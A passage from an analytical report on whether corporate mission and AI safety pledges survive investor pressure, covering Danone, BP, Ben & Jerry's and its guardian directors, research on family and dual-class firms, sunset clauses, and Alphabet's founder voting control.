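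The vote itself cost shareholders nothing, but Danone's shares lost about a quarter of their value over 2020, as the pandemic closed many of the restaurants and cafés that sold its bottled water. Danone's operating margin that year was 14%, compared with roughly 18% at Nestlé and Unilever. In November Faber announced a reorganization with up to 2,000 job cuts. The same month Bluebell Capital, a London hedge fund with a small stake, wrote to the board asking for a new chief executive. Artisan Partners, an American investment firm with about 3% of the shares, made similar demands early in 2021. On 1 March the board offered a compromise in which Faber would give up the chief executive's job and stay on as chairman. Artisan rejected it, and on 14 March the board removed him from both positions.

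Danone had lagged its competitors for years before the board removed Faber, and by most accounts he had also lost the confidence of some directors and senior managers. The common account, that investors punished him for his principles, is partly right, since Bluebell complained that Danone had failed to balance sustainability with returns. But neither fund campaigned to take the mission out of the statutes. That would have required two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, while the board could remove Faber on its own.

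Danone kept its mission after Faber left. Antoine de Saint-Affrique took over in September 2021, and the committee went on publishing its reports. In 2023 Danone added a target of cutting methane emissions from its fresh milk supply by 30% by 2030. But the statutes do not specify how much profit Danone should give up for these goals. In August 2021, before de Saint-Affrique arrived, Danone's American brand Horizon Organic told 89 dairy farms in the northeastern US that it would stop buying their milk, then softened the terms after an outcry. Faber might have done the same. But he had decided how much to spend on the mission, and investors could remove him without changing its wording.

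### BP's retreat from cutting output

In August 2020, BP's new chief executive, Bernard Looney, pledged to cut the company's oil and gas output by 40% by 2030, from the equivalent of about 2.6 million barrels of oil a day to about 1.5 million. None of its large competitors had pledged as large a cut. The figures excluded BP's share of the output of Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. BP halved its dividend the same day, and its shares rose. Oil was cheap at the time, and many big investors were asking oil companies for climate plans.

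Looney himself weakened the pledge in February 2023, when he reduced the planned cut to 25%. On the same day BP announced a record profit of nearly $28 billion for 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. He said that governments and customers wanted energy to be secure and affordable as well as cleaner. No activist investor was campaigning publicly for the change. Shareholders had backed BP's climate plan with 88% of the votes nine months earlier, but that vote was only advisory and the board did not ask them again. A few British pension funds protested by voting against the chairman, Helge Lund, who still won about 90% of the vote.

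This first retreat looks like management's own decision. In the keep-or-break model, the cost of keeping the pledge, *C*, had risen sharply because every barrel left in the ground now meant more lost profit. The jump in the shares showed that investors liked the change, but they had not forced it.

The second retreat is harder to explain. Looney resigned in September 2023 over relationships with colleagues that he had not fully disclosed. A month later Bluebell, the fund that had campaigned against Faber, wrote to BP asking it to drop the planned cuts in output. Reuters reported in October 2024 that BP, by then under Murray Auchincloss, had given up the target. Elliott Management, a much larger American activist fund, emerged as an investor only in February 2025, with a stake of nearly 5%. Later that month BP confirmed that its output would grow to between 2.3 and 2.5 million barrels a day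 by 2030, and cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year. Auchincloss said that BP had gone "too far, too fast".

Going by the dates, Elliott probably did not start this retreat, though it may have pushed BP to go further. Elliott reportedly found even the new plan too timid, and by the end of 2025 both Lund and Auchincloss had left. But managers with disappointing results and no controlling owner know that an investor like Elliott may turn up, and BP's profit had fallen to about $9 billion in 2024. BP's board may have given in early, as Hart and Zingales predicted, or it may simply have changed its mind.

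BP's pledge came under pressure in 2023 because high profits made oil more tempting, and again in 2025 because low profits made investors impatient. A controlling owner could have ignored Bluebell and Elliott, but it is much less clear that one would have overruled Looney in 2023, when the pledge was most expensive.

### Ben & Jerry's and the directors Unilever could not fire

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their company in Vermont in 1978, and kept control through dual-class stock after selling shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and Unilever bought the company the next year. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reconstruct the unusual arrangement that Unilever accepted to win the deal. (Fried, a Harvard law professor, discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected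 to one of the disputes.)

Unilever filled two of the 11 seats on the Ben & Jerry's board. The other nine directors elected one another and their successors, and nobody could remove one unless a majority of the nine asked for it. They had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive, through whom it controlled everyone who worked there.

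Unilever and the directors kept their quarrels private for two decades, although the directors sometimes considered suing. The directors say they once made Unilever drop a plan to close a factory in Vermont.

The board and Unilever broke publicly over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had held the license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's there since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to end sales in the Israeli settlements in those territories. A year later, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line to the announcement saying the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The directors told NBC News that they had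 not agreed to this. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, and Fried and Reiter conclude that Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by leaving Israel.

Unilever faced most of the retaliation. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive to end the boycott. Zinger, a licensee whose contract was running out, had sued Unilever. In June 2022, the company settled by giving him permanent ownership of the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Peltz joined Unilever's board the next month.

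The directors sued, arguing that Unilever had given away trademark rights that were theirs to protect. In a December 2022 settlement, Unilever agreed, among other things, to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever had to consent to her choices but could not unreasonably withhold its consent. She first chose two groups that support boycotting Israel. Unilever refused, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and was censoring them over Gaza. They later alleged that it had also censored them over President Trump. Unilever denied the allegations.

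In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands as a separate listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. New bylaws at Ben & Jerry's limited the independent directors to nine years and applied the limit retroactively, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The bylaws also required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By January 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left on the board.

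The dispute continued through 2026, mostly in Magnum's favor. *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in June Cohen accused Magnum of destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticizing Trump, while Magnum said Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice". Unilever had stopped funding the brand's charitable foundation in 2025 after a dispute over an audit. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the foundation issued this warning in July, although Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it.

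On 21 August a federal judge in New York dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He read the merger agreement as giving the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue about $4.5 million in missed payments, according to Stempel (2026), *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

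Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the foundation entirely. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The three have experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*), so on paper they are not obvious corporate loyalists. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and Magnum has accused her of abusive and discriminatory conduct as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum at the start of December (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's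 while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

### Why Fried and Reiter distrust guardians

Fried and Reiter call the nine directors "self-appointed mission guardians". The directors chose their own successors and could overrule the company's only investor on matters within the mission. In Fried and Reiter's account, a company adopts such guardians when its designers want it to serve society and do not trust directors chosen by investors to do that. The designers must then assume that people who answer to nobody can represent society, which Fried and Reiter consider a weak assumption. A company can reward an executive for higher profits, but benefiting society is too open-ended a goal to tie a bonus to. Guardians therefore have no financial reason to pursue the mission well, and investors cannot dismiss them if they fail to.

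Earlier critics mostly worried that guardians would do too little. Fried and Reiter cite Roberto Tallarita, who argued in 2023 that even creative governance structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive, and Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who call the influence of such directors "largely symbolic". Fried and Reiter accept this but warn that guardians may also do too much.

In the keep-or-break model, *a* is zero for a guardian with no financial stake. A guardian who values a pledge at $1 million will then keep it even if this costs other people $10 billion. Such a guardian can hold out when a shareholder would sell, but has no personal reason to stop when the cost is out of all proportion.

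Fried and Reiter see giving up profit for the mission as the guardians' job, so they don't count investor losses alone as failure. They use the term "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. In the Ben & Jerry's case, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and the ice cream that the directors wanted out of the territories can now be sold there permanently. Fried and Reiter also apply the term to the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023.

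Fried and Reiter favor giving a large majority of investors the power to remove the guardians, a "kill switch" like the one Anthropic has for its trust. The switch is meant for unreasonable guardians, and its existence should deter guardians from doing anything that would make investors use it. Fried and Reiter do not expect investors to use it against guardians who are protecting humanity from a real danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. They concede that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove, so their argument is much more complete as advice to investors than as advice to the public.

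### Three firms and an untested remedy

By one count, only three companies have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if these were a random sample, two failures in three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere between about 9% and 99%. OpenAI inherited its guardians from its start as a nonprofit, so only two of the three chose the arrangement freely. Fried acknowledged that Anthropic's version is untested (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

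The count depends on which companies it excludes. It leaves out Bosch and Patagonia, which have guardians but no outside investors. It also leaves out the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. These have both, but the foundations that control them need the companies' profits to pay for a school or for medical research, so guardians and investors mostly want the same thing. These exclusions seem reasonable, but the count also omits guardians with narrower powers. For 41 years, the national directors of The Times could overrule Murdoch's company on the choice of editors, and they used that power in 2013 without doing anyone much harm. A guardian with a veto over one kind of decision may be a safer design than one with a general duty to look after a social mission.

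The amount of harm the Ben & Jerry's directors did is also uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period around the announcement, and Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results the same week, and the news article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. Their source for the chief executive's departure links it to a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK and to Peltz's arrival. The pension funds clearly sold because of the boycott, but how much it contributed to the fall in market value and the chief executive's departure is guesswork.

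A more serious difficulty is that Unilever, not the directors, gave Zinger his permanent rights. Unilever could do this because the directors controlled neither the money nor the chief executive. On this reading, Ben & Jerry's had guardians who were too weak to carry out their own decision, which is close to what the older critics predicted. The 2026 ruling supports this reading, since the directors turned out to have responsibilities that they mostly could not enforce in court. Fried and Reiter partly anticipate this objection, replying that everyone, including Unilever, treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years, and that the directors did considerable damage during that time. They also suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Clearer drafting would help with misjudgment, but it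 would not change the behavior of directors who mainly wanted to take a stand.

Fried and Reiter's best evidence may be how the mission changed. The social priorities that Unilever agreed to in 2000 included sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and the articles of incorporation described the mission as "nonpartisan". Nobody then seems to have imagined a boycott in the Middle East. The directors considered the boycott part of their responsibility, while Fried and Reiter think it plainly fell outside. Whoever is right, people who choose their own successors can move a long way from the original purpose in 20 years. An AI lab's guardians would also be interpreting a phrase like "the benefit of humanity", which is far vaguer than anything in the Ben & Jerry's documents.

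The kill switch limits that drift by giving the final decision to investors, who bear the cost of the guardians' caution. Danone is a discouraging precedent because its shareholders approved the mission almost unanimously, but less than nine months later a few of them helped push out its main champion, probably without strong feelings about the mission itself. An AI guardian who blocked a lucrative model would be asking investors to accept a certain loss now to prevent a harm that, if the guardian is right, will never happen. Investors could sincerely call that unreasonable. Fried and Reiter assume that investors will recognize a real danger, but the investors and the guardian would be arguing about whether the danger is real.

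A high threshold for removal would help, because a few impatient funds could not reach it alone. But the switch can also influence guardians without being used. Fried told Gioino that if investors really dislike what guardians are planning, he expects the guardians to "back off". That would reassure an investor, but someone relying on the safety pledge could not tell whether the guardians had given way in private or had never had a reason to object.

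A court or a regulator, rather than investors, could hold the power to remove a lab's guardians. Similarly, at The Times, a minister had to consent before anyone could change the rules. Giving a court or regulator this power would deal with guardians who stray from their purpose, without letting shareholders dismiss them. It would not solve another problem that Fried and Reiter raise, which is that guardians at one or two labs can do little good if competitors without guardians take up the profitable projects they turn down.

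## What studies of many firms show about founder control and sunset clauses

The disputes at The Times, Danone and Ben & Jerry's show how promises fail, but not whether controlled companies keep their promises more often than other companies do. Answering that requires comparing many companies, and AI safety pledges are too few and too recent for such a comparison. The closest substitute is research on an older promise, the unwritten understanding that a company will keep its workers when sales fall.

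### Jobs, wages and pensions

Shleifer and Summers expected family owners to keep this promise better than others, since no bidder can replace them. Sraer and Thesmar (2006), in *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms*, tested this idea on roughly 420 French listed companies a year from 1994 to 2000. They measured how much each company's workforce changed when average sales in its industry changed. For every 10% fall in industry sales, companies run by a founder's descendant cut their workforce by 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points less than companies with dispersed owners. For companies still run by their founder, the estimated difference was smaller and not statistically significant. This is discouraging for AI companies, where nearly all the controllers are founders.

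The heirs' companies also had steadier sales. When industry sales fell by 10%, their sales fell by about two percentage points less than those of companies with dispersed owners. Much of their job stability may therefore reflect safer lines of business rather than kept promises.

Ellul, Pagano and Schivardi (2015), in *Employment and Wage Insurance within Firms*, dealt with this problem by also looking at unexpected changes in each company's own sales. They followed 7,710 listed companies in 41 countries between 1988 and 2012. In 2,359 of these, a family was the largest shareholder, owned at least 25% of the equity and took part in management. A 10% fall in industry sales reduced employment by 1.2% to 1.9% at the other companies but hardly changed it at the family firms. Changes in a company's own sales produced the same pattern.

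Family firms protected jobs almost completely against temporary falls in sales, but offset only 32% to 41% of the effect of lasting ones, and even that estimate was imprecise. Those close to insolvency protected jobs no better than other companies close to insolvency. Family firms also did not protect pay, which varied more with sales than at other companies and was about 5% lower on average. Ellul and colleagues think workers accept the lower pay in return for security, although they could not rule out differences in skill as the cause. The version that Ellul, Pagano and Schivardi published in 2018 supports their explanation. Jobs at family firms were steadier, and the wage discount larger, where the state offered less unemployment insurance and job security was therefore worth more to workers.

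This is decent evidence that some controlling owners keep expensive promises, at least when they get cheaper labor in return. But the families' protection was weakest against lasting shocks, and a cautious AI lab would face such a shock if a competitor permanently overtook it.

Pensions provide a test of what happens after control of a company changes. In the 1980s, many American companies had pension funds that held more than they legally owed workers. An owner could close the plan and keep the surplus, even if workers had expected it to go towards more generous pensions. Pontiff, Shleifer and Weisbach (1990), in *Reversions of Excess Pension Assets after Takeovers*, examined 413 takeovers and found that buyers took a surplus within two years in 15.1% of hostile takeovers and 8.4% of friendly ones. Where they did, the surplus accounted for only about 11% of the premium they had paid for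 the company.

The difference supports Shleifer and Summers, but about 85% of hostile buyers left the surplus alone during those two years. Existing managers also took surpluses without any takeover. *The Role of Pension Plans in the Market for Corporate Control*, from the Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI), describes a study by Mitchell and Mulherin for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Only 34 of the 313 plans that companies closed between 1980 and 1987 were closed within a year after a change of owner. Hostile buyers can be worse than friendly ones even if most broken promises have nothing to do with takeovers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Underside of Hedge Fund Activism* (2021) warns that activist hedge funds now press for the money as shareholders, without buying the company.

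### Environmental and social conduct

Research on pollution comes closer to AI safety, because most of the people who benefit from a company's restraint are not its workers or customers. It also includes a rare attempt to measure *M*, the value a controller places on doing the right thing. In *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions* (2024, revised May 2026), Dyck, Lins and colleagues studied 3,769 companies in 35 countries outside the United States. They used an AI system to look for signs that each controlling family cared about the environment, such as donations, public advocacy, work with environmental groups, green investments outside the company and support for environmental policies. They then compared the companies' reported carbon emissions in 2023 and 2024.

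Companies whose controlling families showed little environmental concern emitted about 25% more carbon than comparable companies with dispersed owners, while those with greener families emitted about the same. The results also depended on the probable cost of cutting emissions, which Dyck and colleagues could judge only roughly, by country and industry. Companies with green families emitted 10% to 24% less than those with dispersed owners where cuts were probably cheap. Where cuts were probably expensive, family-controlled companies emitted about 20% to 50% more, whatever the family's views.

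This is the most worrying result here for anyone relying on a founder's good intentions, since such intentions seemed to help only when acting on them cost little. But it may overstate the problem for founders with dual-class stock. Controlling families often own a large part of their company, so they bear far more of the cost of cleaning it up than a founder with 2% of the stock would. The measure of concern also relies on public gestures, which a family can make for its image.

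Ginglinger (2026) reviews the wider literature in *Are Family Firms Greener?* and concludes nearly the opposite, that family firms "promise less but deliver more". In one of the larger studies in the review, Borsuk and colleagues examined about 6,600 listed companies in 42 countries during the 2010s. Family firms were less likely than others to commit publicly to cutting emissions, yet they emitted less. The suggested explanation is that hired managers make public commitments to impress investors, which controlling families have less need to do. If this is right, counting published pledges would underrate controlled companies.

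Dyck and colleagues object that about two-thirds of the emissions figures in that study were estimates for companies that had not reported their own, and that dirtier companies may be less likely to report. The objection is serious, but it does not apply to all the evidence in the review. A study of 773 European companies also found lower emissions at family firms, using records that companies must submit to the EU's emissions trading system. Its data end in 2014, so the two sides may also be describing different periods.

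Ginglinger's review includes a study by Li and Wu of 54,599 companies between 2007 and 2015. It followed some of them before and after they joined the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary set of commitments on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption. Privately held companies had significantly fewer harmful incidents after joining, while companies listed on the stock market did not. Most private companies have a few owners who know one another, so the result favors concentrated ownership. But the study does not separate the effect of having a controlling owner from the effect of being unlisted, so a listed company with a powerful founder could resemble either group.

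Two studies of corporate social responsibility (CSR) at American companies with dual-class stock are hard to reconcile. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CSR performance of dual-class firms in different life cycle stages*, used data from 1991 to 2018. They found that young dual-class companies put fewer resources into CSR than companies with a single class of shares, but mature ones did better than their single-class equivalents. Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021), in *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, found that the further insiders' votes exceeded their economic stake, the worse the company's CSR record was, especially toward employees and the community. That gap tends to widen as a company gets older, so the 2021 finding suggests that mature companies would do worse. Both studies report correlations, and neither tracks whether a company kept a particular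 promise.

### How dual-class companies change with age

Most research on dual-class stock measures how much investors will pay for the shares, not whether companies keep their pledges. Breaking an expensive pledge can raise a company's value, and a founder who keeps one may look the same in the data as a founder who wastes money. These studies can still help show whether controllers behave differently after ten years than they did at the start, which matters for any long-lasting pledge.

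An influential early study by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick in 2010 looked separately at insiders' economic ownership and their votes. It found that companies were worth more when insiders owned a larger share of the economic value and less when they had more of the votes. The results became statistically weaker once the researchers allowed for the possibility that certain kinds of company choose dual-class stock. The study did not look at company age.

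Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, followed American companies from their stock market listing, using data from 1980 to 2019. Dual-class companies started with higher valuations than similar single-class ones. An earlier summary, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (2018), put the initial difference at 11%. Mendoza College of Business, where Cremers worked, reported that the difference became insignificant about six years after listing. Cremers and colleagues suggest that investors first pay for a founder's vision, and that conflicts of interest grow as the founder's economic stake shrinks relative to their voting power.

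Not every study finds an initial premium. *What's in a vote?* (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, 2008) found that dual-class companies traded at lower prices relative to their fundamentals than single-class companies, both at listing and for at least five years afterwards. The difference in findings may be partly because the studies use different companies for comparison.

Companies that list with dual-class stock may differ from others in ways that no data set records. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019, revised August 2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing companies that switched share structure with companies that did not, using data from 1971 to 2022. Of about 1,150 American companies that had dual-class stock at some time, about 230 adopted it after starting with one class, and about 350 later gave it up.

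Its theory of why the effects change over time applies quite well to pledges. A founder first decides how hard to work on projects that are valuable only inside the company. Later the founder diverts part of the company's cash flow to private ends, and the diverted fraction grows with the number of years in control, *t*:

*b*(*t*) = φ(1 − e^(−τ*t*)).

The fraction the founder takes starts at zero and rises toward a ceiling, φ, at a speed set by τ. With an invented ceiling of 20% and a τ of 0.1 a year, the founder takes about 8% after five years and 13% after ten. Shareholders with enough votes would dismiss the founder once the hard work was done. A founder who expects this works less hard from the start. Permanent control leads the founder to work harder but also to take more later.

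In the year a company adopted dual-class stock, its Tobin's *q*, the ratio of its market value to the value of its assets, rose by 0.21 relative to companies that kept a single class. Most of the gain lasted for five years, but it had essentially disappeared by the tenth. The number of patents also rose and stayed higher. When a company no more than 12 years old announced that it was adopting dual-class stock, its shares gained an average of 2.9%. The reaction was 3.5 percentage points lower for older companies.

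In the keep-or-break model, this would mean that *B*, the private benefit that can tempt a controller to break a pledge, grows with time in control. The evidence is indirect. Mature dual-class companies were slower to cut investment when opportunities were poor, and the extra price of high-vote shares rose as companies aged. Neither result shows that an older founder cares less about safety.

In a 2018 analysis, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared dual-class companies with and without sunset clauses. Seven or more years after listing, those with permanent special votes traded at a significant discount to those with a sunset. The small number that had given up dual-class stock also rose in value. Kim and colleagues found instead that companies without a sunset lost value at first when they gave up their special votes, and later recovered.

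Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, conclude that the evidence on how dual-class shares affect company value is inconclusive, as they did in a survey 18 years earlier. They also found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, report that these chief executives stay a median of 5.6 years after listing, against 4.4 at similar single-class companies. But single-class companies are easier to buy, and the difference disappears when those sales are excluded. A founder can step down as chief executive and keep the votes, so a change of chief executive need not mean a change of controller.

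Investors keep buying shares in companies with dual-class stock. According to Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), 37 of the 90 operating companies that listed in the United States in 2025, or 41%, had dual-class stock, compared with an average of 10% since 1980. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 had it. Ritter counts 14% for 2005, while Bebchuk and Kastiel reported 1%, so the growth since then has been smaller than their figures suggest.

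Ritter also calculates the three-year returns of investors who bought at the end of the first day of trading. The last column compares each company with an established one of similar size and a similar ratio of market value to accounting value.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
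| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Dual-class technology companies had much higher average returns than the rest, but there are only 309 of them, and a few huge successes can raise the average a lot. Founders with the most promising companies may also be the ones who can demand extra votes. The figures help explain why investors accept founder control, but they cannot show that founder control caused the higher returns.

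### Three kinds of sunset clause

A time-based sunset turns high-vote shares into ordinary ones after a fixed number of years. An event-based sunset does so when something happens to the founder, usually death, incapacity or departure. The special share held by Anthropic's founders has a sunset of this kind. An ownership-based, or dilution-based, sunset takes effect when the founder's stake or the number of high-vote shares falls below a set level.

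Founders seem to prefer ownership-based sunsets to time-based ones. Jenkins (2025), a writer for the legal website TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that 120 companies have an ownership-based sunset and only 24 a time-based one. He counts six time-based clauses that take effect within seven years, the limit that the Council of Institutional Investors recommends, and 28 that take between eight and 50 years, although these add up to 34, not 24. Event-based clauses are harder to count because charters name so many different events. Winden's *Sunrise, sunset*, a study of the terms in 123 companies' charters, argues that choosing these events carefully can give founders freedom at first and investors a say later. It places much of the responsibility for that choice on the law firms that represent founders.

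The argument for a sunset is that controllers rarely give up control voluntarily, even when keeping it harms the company. Suppose ending a founder's special votes would make the company $1 billion more valuable. A founder with 5% of the stock would gain $50 million, and would refuse if control were worth more to them than that. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want special votes to expire unless shareholders unconnected to the controller agree to extend them. Evidence that the benefits of dual-class stock fade after six to ten years supports their proposal, although an earlier version of the study behind it (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) describes its support for sunsets as mild.

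Fisch and Davidoff Solomon replied in 2019 that a fixed date is arbitrary, because companies develop at different speeds and nobody can know at the time of listing whether a founder's plan will need five years or 20. As the date approaches, a controller might also sell the company early, rush a project, or take private benefits before losing power. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon prefer sunsets tied to the founder's departure or a fall in the founder's stake, because these end special votes when the reason for them has gone.

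Kim and colleagues add that a sunset may weaken a founder's effort from the start, because the founder can expect to gain less later. They cite as evidence that companies with a sunset showed no such fall in value when they gave up dual-class stock. This is suggestive at best, because companies that accept a sunset may differ in other ways. *Riding off into the Sunset*, a study of recent American listings, found that companies with sunsets did better after listing than those without, especially when the sunset was set to end dual-class stock on the founder's death, incapacity or departure.

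Others object to making any sunset compulsory. Sharfman, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019, called dual-class structures "simply the result of private ordering", meaning terms that founders and investors agree on between themselves. The argument is reasonable for investors, who can refuse to buy the shares, but members of the public who rely on a safety pledge have no part in the agreement.

A company can also postpone a sunset. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, would have ended its founder's special votes once high-vote shares made up less than 10% of all stock. In 2020, as that threshold approached, the company proposed replacing it with a fixed date in December 2025. It made the change conditional on approval by independent directors and by a majority of the votes held by shareholders other than the founder, and obtained both. A Delaware judge dismissed a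 shareholder's lawsuit over the change in 2022.

### What a sunset does to a pledge

A sunset clause limits the damage a controller can do if they stop believing in a safety pledge, because shareholders will eventually be able to elect different directors. But if the controller has kept the pledge against shareholders' wishes, the clause also sets the date when that protection ends. Investors who dislike the pledge can wait for that date, and engineers or customers who care about it may stop relying on it a year or two early.

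An event-based sunset has no deadline known in advance, and it keeps the founder's heirs from inheriting the votes. But when it takes effect, the company loses both the person who defended the pledge and that person's voting power at once, possibly overnight. Aran and colleagues found that most chief executives of dual-class companies left well before any sunset took effect, so a clause triggered by leaving office could end a founder's control much sooner than a ten-year limit.

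Ownership-based sunsets take control away from founders with tiny stakes. In the keep-or-break model, these founders lose the least money by keeping an expensive pledge. They also lose the least by being reckless, and no charter provision can separate the founders who would keep a pledge from those who would be reckless.

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose letting shareholders vote on whether to extend the founder's control. This would help only if shareholders judged the founder by the pledge as well as by the share price. The company could also write the pledge into its charter before the sunset and require a large majority to change it. That would protect the pledge's wording but not the spending on it, as at Danone.

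A charter could instead end a founder's special votes if the founder withdrew the pledge. Breaking the pledge would then mean losing something the founder values, however small the founder's financial stake. Someone independent of the founder would still have to decide whether a rewritten safety framework counted as a withdrawal.

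## Google: founders' voting control and the withdrawn pledge on weapons and surveillance

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. There is no public evidence that they ordered the change, but they had the power to prevent it. Alphabet has no rule that takes votes away from the founders if Google withdraws a pledge, and they kept all of theirs.

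### Three classes of stock

Alphabet's three classes of stock have the same claim on its profits but different voting rights. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company, gives the breakdown for April 2026:

| Class | Main holders | Votes per share | Share of all stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Public | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B | Founders and a few early insiders | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
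| C | Public and employees | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), so they control the company only when they agree. Each must own at least as many Class C shares as Class B shares, so together they own at least 12.3% of all the stock. If keeping a pledge cost Alphabet $10 billion, they would bear about $1.2 billion of that, while their holdings were worth more than $500 billion in June 2026.

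According to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), a Class B share becomes an ordinary Class A share when its owner sells it or gives it away, with exceptions for estate planning and transfers between the two founders. On April's figures, Page and Brin would lose their joint voting majority if they sold or gave away about 71 million of their 748 million Class B shares. New stock is much less of a threat to their majority, since Alphabet could issue about 780 million more voting shares, worth about $275 billion at June's price, before the founders fell below half of the votes.

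A founder's Class B shares also become ordinary shares when he dies. He can leave his voting power to the other founder, but only for nine months. After that, the survivor would have 34% to 36% of the votes, still a lot of influence but no longer a majority. Sherman (2019), in *Page and Brin Might Be Leaving Google Management but Their Control*, reports that Google's original charter had a loophole that might have let a trust keep the extra votes forever. A lawyer who examined Alphabet's 2015 charter told Sherman that it closed the loophole.

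Page and Brin kept voting control of Alphabet after giving up their executive jobs. They stepped down as chief executive and president in December 2019, when Sundar Pichai took over, but kept their board seats and 51.2% of the votes.

### What the founders told investors

Page defended this control in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, written for its 2004 stock market listing. He warned investors that they would have little influence over strategy, and argued that outside pressure tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities for quarterly results. He also wrote that dual-class stock would help Google meet its "responsibility to the world". Under the heading "Don't be evil", he said Google would do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains".

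Page expected this to make shareholders richer in the long run. Like the founders Goshen and Hamdani defend, he did not promise to keep a principle that would permanently lower profits. One of his models was Dow Jones, whose controlling family sold it to Murdoch three years later.

By 2012 the founders feared that issuing stock to pay employees and buy companies would gradually dilute their votes. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, published that April, they announced the non-voting Class C shares. The company's chief legal officer added that he expected shareholders to approve the plan because Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive, supported it and held most of the votes.

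Shareholders sued in Delaware. The 2013 settlement required Google to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded below its other stock, as Fortune's *The truth about Google's stock split* (2013) explained. Google later paid about $522 million. The founders had already agreed to give up some of their votes if they sold Class C shares. The settlement made that agreement hard to change. A committee of independent directors must recommend any amendment, every director except Page and Brin must approve it, and Alphabet must announce it 30 days in advance.

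Google can thus make a promise that its founders cannot quietly drop, as it did when settling a lawsuit with investors, but its pledge on weapons had no comparable protection.

### Project Maven and the 2018 AI Principles

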